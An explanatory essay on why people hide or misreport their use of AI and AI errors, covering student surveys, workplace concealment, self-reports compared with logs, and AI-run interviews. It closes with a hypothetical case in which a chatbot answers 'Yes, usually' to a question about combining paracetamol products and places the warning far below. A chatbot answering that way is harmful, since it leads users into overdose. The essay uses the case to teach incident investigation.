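People who admit to using AI against their employer's rules can also lose their jobs. Gloucestershire Police dismissed a member of staff who had broken the force's rules by using AI through personal accounts that got around its blocks. Three participants in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, used AI on their own laptops to avoid trouble at work. If it gave them faulty code, their employers' logs would not show where the code came from.

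Even where AI is allowed, people who report its errors may have to admit their own. An accountant who reports that a chatbot gave him the wrong tax rate also reveals that he didn't check it. According to TechInformed, 66% of employees in a global study relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, so many would be in his position.

Enthusiasm for AI can also silence people. One lecturer in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* preferred not to mention an unsuccessful trial of AI to colleagues who were "in love with AI" and wouldn't listen to criticism of it. Even if an employer removes the shame of using AI, staff may not report its failures.

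### The students and their peers

*Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling, Kale and Imas, 2026), the best-known attempt to measure hidden AI use, surveyed 338 University of Chicago undergraduates about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60% said they used AI themselves, but the figure for peers was about 90%.

Ling and colleagues then showed the two figures to a separate group of 98 undergraduates and asked what might explain the gap. The students mostly pointed to shame. Some said that admitting to AI use meant admitting that you were lazy or couldn't do the work alone, and one mentioned the fear of expulsion. The researchers concluded that social desirability bias was a key reason for the gap.

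The students could also have overestimated how much their peers used ChatGPT, because a classmate who has it open on a laptop is easier to notice than one who doesn't. The Hechinger Report points out that students often overestimate how much their peers drink, too.

The two percentages may not measure the same thing. The Hechinger Report says that 90% believed "the average student" used AI, and Imas describes the question as being about a representative friend. Suppose that 60% of students use AI, and that all students know this and answer honestly. They should all say that the average student uses AI, because most students do, so the figure for peers would be 100%. According to the University of Chicago's account of the study, both questions should produce the same percentage, but that is true only if students estimate a share or each describe a peer chosen at random.

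The answers about frequency don't have this problem. Students' most common answer for their own use was zero to one day a week, while their median answer for peers was four to five days. Students may still overestimate their peers' use, because they see heavy users most often.

The follow-up also cannot settle how much of the gap comes from dishonesty, because its participants were explaining other people's answers and could be wrong about their motives. They are more reliable on the norm itself, since they know whether students look down on AI use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas acknowledges that the researchers had no ground truth but puts the real figure at about 90%. He bases this partly on having seen ChatGPT open on laptops during his classes, the same kind of evidence that may have misled the students.

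Other evidence makes some under-reporting likely, so the Chicago figure of 60% is probably too low. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used a list experiment with Vietnamese undergraduates and found almost three times as much AI cheating as direct questions did. But list experiments can also count innocent people as guilty, as they did with Ugandan taxpayers, and these studies can't show how far the Chicago figure is below the true rate.

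### Hidden use at work

Surveys differ widely on how many workers hide their AI use. HR Grapevine's *Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work?* (2025) reports that 57% of employees in a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne admitted concealing how they used AI. The study covered 47 countries and, according to Melbourne Business School, more than 32,000 employees. But when the software company Atlassian surveyed 1,006 American office workers in 2026, nearly 80% said they were open about their AI use with managers and peers.

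Both results could be right. An employee may tell her manager that she uses AI and still pass off one AI-written report as her own work. She could then answer both surveys honestly and count as open in one and as concealing in the other. The surveys also covered different countries and kinds of worker, and were conducted more than a year apart.

Rule-breaking is just as hard to measure. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that almost one in ten of 25,000 British workers told the consulting firm Deloitte they had used an AI tool their employer had banned or would disapprove of. Cyberhaven, a security firm that tracks how data moves in hundreds of companies, found that a third of employees had used AI through personal accounts. Some employers allow personal accounts, so the gap between these figures doesn't measure lying, but it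 does show why a company shouldn't treat its approved tools as a complete record of its employees' AI use.

Workers have reason to be careful about disclosing that they use AI. Atlassian asked 961 office workers to judge the same email from an imaginary colleague. Those who learned that the colleague had used AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend them for an important project. The penalty for seeming lazy almost disappeared among people whose own workplaces celebrated AI.

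Workers who feel pressure to use AI may exaggerate their use of it rather than hide it. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees have lied about how much AI helped them. If a company adjusted every survey upwards to account for hidden use, it would add to these exaggerations.

Being watched can also change how people use AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to categorise images using AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings would help decide who got better-paid work. Workers changed their answers to match the AI's in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator could see only their accuracy. When the evaluator could also see how often they did this, the figure fell to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

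Their fear had some basis. When Almog had returning workers rate each other, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer. This complicates the use of logs as ground truth when investigating AI failures. A monitored operator's log may accurately record what he did, but he may have worked differently because he knew his boss could read it.

### Self-reports against usage logs

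Researchers who have both a person's report and the logs can see what kinds of use the report leaves out. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave some undergraduates at Middlebury College logged-in ChatGPT accounts while they studied a topic and wrote an essay. About a week later, the students reported how they had used AI.

| Purpose | Students who did it, by the logs | Students who reported it | Shortfall |
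|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 56% | 46% | 18% |
| Drafting text | 29% | 17% | 41% |
| Editing text | 23% | 14% | 39% |

Forgetting could explain some of the shortfall in every row, but it doesn't obviously explain why the shortfall was about twice as large for having AI write or edit as for having it explain something. Students may have left out the uses that made them look less capable, although the experiment explicitly allowed all of them. Or they may not have thought of a reworded sentence as "editing", while the language model that sorted the logs into categories may have applied that label more broadly.

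People can also be wrong about habits they don't seem to be hiding. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) studied how people ask chatbots about personal matters, distinguishing requests for a verdict ("Should I leave him?") from requests for help thinking the matter through. Fifty-two people ranked their own uses and then uploaded their chat histories, about 140,000 messages in all.

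Only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named their most frequent kind of use. When asking for some kind of verdict was among a participant's three most common uses, they ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for uses that did not seek a verdict. One participant "felt a little gross" on seeing the results. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may not realise how often they ask for verdicts, partly because they dislike thinking about things that threaten their self-image.

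Participants may have understood the categories differently from how the software applied them to their messages. But after seeing the analysis, with examples from their own chats, 92% agreed that it was accurate, though some may have deferred to it because it looked authoritative.

People seem to report how much they use a system more accurately than how they use it. *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis at Delft (Voncken, 2025), found that reported and logged use matched fairly well in minutes per session and sessions per day. Survey respondents more often described writing paragraph-length prompts, while the logs contained many more one-line prompts. The thesis compared two unlinked groups of 24, so individual differences may explain part of this mismatch. Even so, investigators would be unwise to rely on users' memories of what they typed.

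People who share their chat histories could be unusual, too. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found that people who donated their histories and people who didn't had almost the same median number of conversations a day (0.252 and 0.259), which is somewhat reassuring. But both groups were established ChatGPT users whom the researchers had already selected, so the comparison can't show how donors differ from the general public.

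### Operators' reports of AI errors

In 2023, David Lyell and colleagues analysed 266 safety reports about medical devices that use machine learning, drawn from a US Food and Drug Administration database. They attributed 93% of the events to a problem with the device and 7% to how someone used it. But the events involving a mistake in use were about four times as likely to have harmed a patient.

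Mistakes by staff who use a medical device, such as misreading its output, may be rare and dangerous, or they may be common but seldom reported until a patient gets hurt. A nurse will find it harder to report that she misread a scanner's output than to report a faulty scanner, because she has to blame herself. The database can't show which explanation is right because it contains only reported events. A hospital could find out by comparing reports with a random sample of the device's logs and patients' charts, as researchers have done for other kinds of harm.

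Software operators can also be sincerely wrong about how AI affects their work, as the developers in METR's trial were. Asking them more privately would not have corrected their mistake.

### When the interviewer is an AI

People who hide things to avoid another person's judgement might tell more to a machine. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues tested this in health-screening interviews conducted by an animated figure on a screen. They led some participants to believe that a computer controlled the figure and others that a human did. Participants who thought it was a computer said they were less afraid of disclosing things and tried less hard to make a good impression. Observers also rated them as more willing to disclose. These measures of willingness don't show whether the answers were more accurate.

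AI can now conduct entire interviews. In a 2025 field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel compared human interviewers with an AI voice agent. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in both cases. The AI-led interviews drew out more job-relevant information and resulted in 12% more job offers. But applicants want to impress their interviewer, so this is better evidence that an AI can run a useful interview than that people will admit their mistakes to an AI.

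In December 2025 Anthropic published results from Anthropic Interviewer, which used Claude to interview 1,250 professionals about AI: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. In the general group, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. In the same group, 65% said that AI mainly helped them with their work instead of doing it for them, whereas Anthropic's analysis of Claude conversations had classed 47% of use that way. The interviews and conversations came from different people, so the gap is only suggestive, but the self-reports leaned towards the more creditable use, as they did at Middlebury.

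*The Fabricated Front* (2026) treats similar confessions as evidence for using AI interviewers. Workers told Claude about concealment that they kept from managers and clients, and the paper argues that they did so because Claude had no stake in their competence and no power to punish them. The same would be true of a human researcher from outside the company, and in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), workers told researchers about hiding AI use from colleagues. To show that the AI interviewer made a difference, a study would need to randomly assign people to a human or an AI and ask both groups the same questions.

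Users may hold back when they are interviewed by the company whose product they are criticising, either to be polite or because they fear losing their accounts. A user who hopes for a refund might exaggerate. Users interviewed by a machine still have a human audience if staff will read their answers. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) explains that when OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users through a pop-up window, it linked their responses to internal user identifiers. That let the researchers compare answers with conversations, but it meant the survey could at best be confidential, not anonymous.

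A company could test whether users are less willing to report an AI's failures to it than to an independent body. It could find 400 consenting users whose logs contain a confirmed wrong answer, and randomly assign half to an interview run by the company and half to one run by the independent body. The same AI would ask both groups the same questions, and only the organisation receiving the transcripts would differ. If 60% would mention the wrong answer to the independent body and 50% to the company, the standard error of the difference would be about 5 points, so a test of this size would detect the difference only about half the time. The company would need more users, whom it could find through the logs it already has.

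### Questioning a user about a harmful answer

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take a cold remedy with his usual painkiller. He reads the answer as a yes. Both products contain paracetamol, and he exceeds the daily limit for two days before a pharmacist notices. He presses the chatbot's "report" button, and an interviewer from the company calls him the next day.

1. **His safety.** The interviewer first asks how he is and whether he has had medical advice since the pharmacist noticed. If he hasn't, she helps him reach urgent medical care and leaves the interview for later.

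2. **Who is listening.** She says, "I work for the company that makes the chatbot. Two people on our safety team will read your answers, and they'll be able to see your name. Your answers won't affect your account. Good and bad experiences are equally useful to us." She must be able to keep these promises.

3. **One episode, from memory.** Before either of them opens the conversation, she says, "Take me back to that evening. Tell me what happened, from when you first thought of asking until you took the tablets." She doesn't ask how he normally uses the chatbot. He says that it told him the combination was safe.

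4. **The saved conversation.** She then asks him to open it and share the relevant part, including the messages that led up to the question. He may remove anything private, as long as he marks where he removed it. With his permission, the company also records the model version and any saved instructions or memories that could have influenced the answer. The chatbot's reply began "Yes, usually", and a warning about paracetamol appeared six paragraphs later.

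5. **What he saw.** She doesn't tell him that he missed the warning. She asks, "Which parts of this do you remember reading?" He remembers only the first lines, because he was reading on his phone in a pharmacy queue. The log alone would have suggested that the chatbot had warned him.

6. **What he did next.** "Some people look elsewhere after an answer like this, and some don't. What did you do?" This makes it easier to say that he checked nothing. She also asks when he took each dose, and notes which times he remembers and which he is guessing.

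7. **His own judgement.** She finishes with "What, if anything, should the answer have done differently?" Asking "How did the chatbot mislead you?" would supply the conclusion, while "Did you read the whole answer?" would sound like blame. He says it should have asked which cold remedy he meant.

The interviewer keeps the user's first account separate from what he added after seeing the conversation, and copies the exact words of the AI's reply beside both. The safety team can then search for other conversations in which the reply to a question about a dangerous combination began with "yes" and the warning came much further down. If the team finds 300, it still won't know how many people took the tablets, but it can contact a random sample of those users and ask what they did next.
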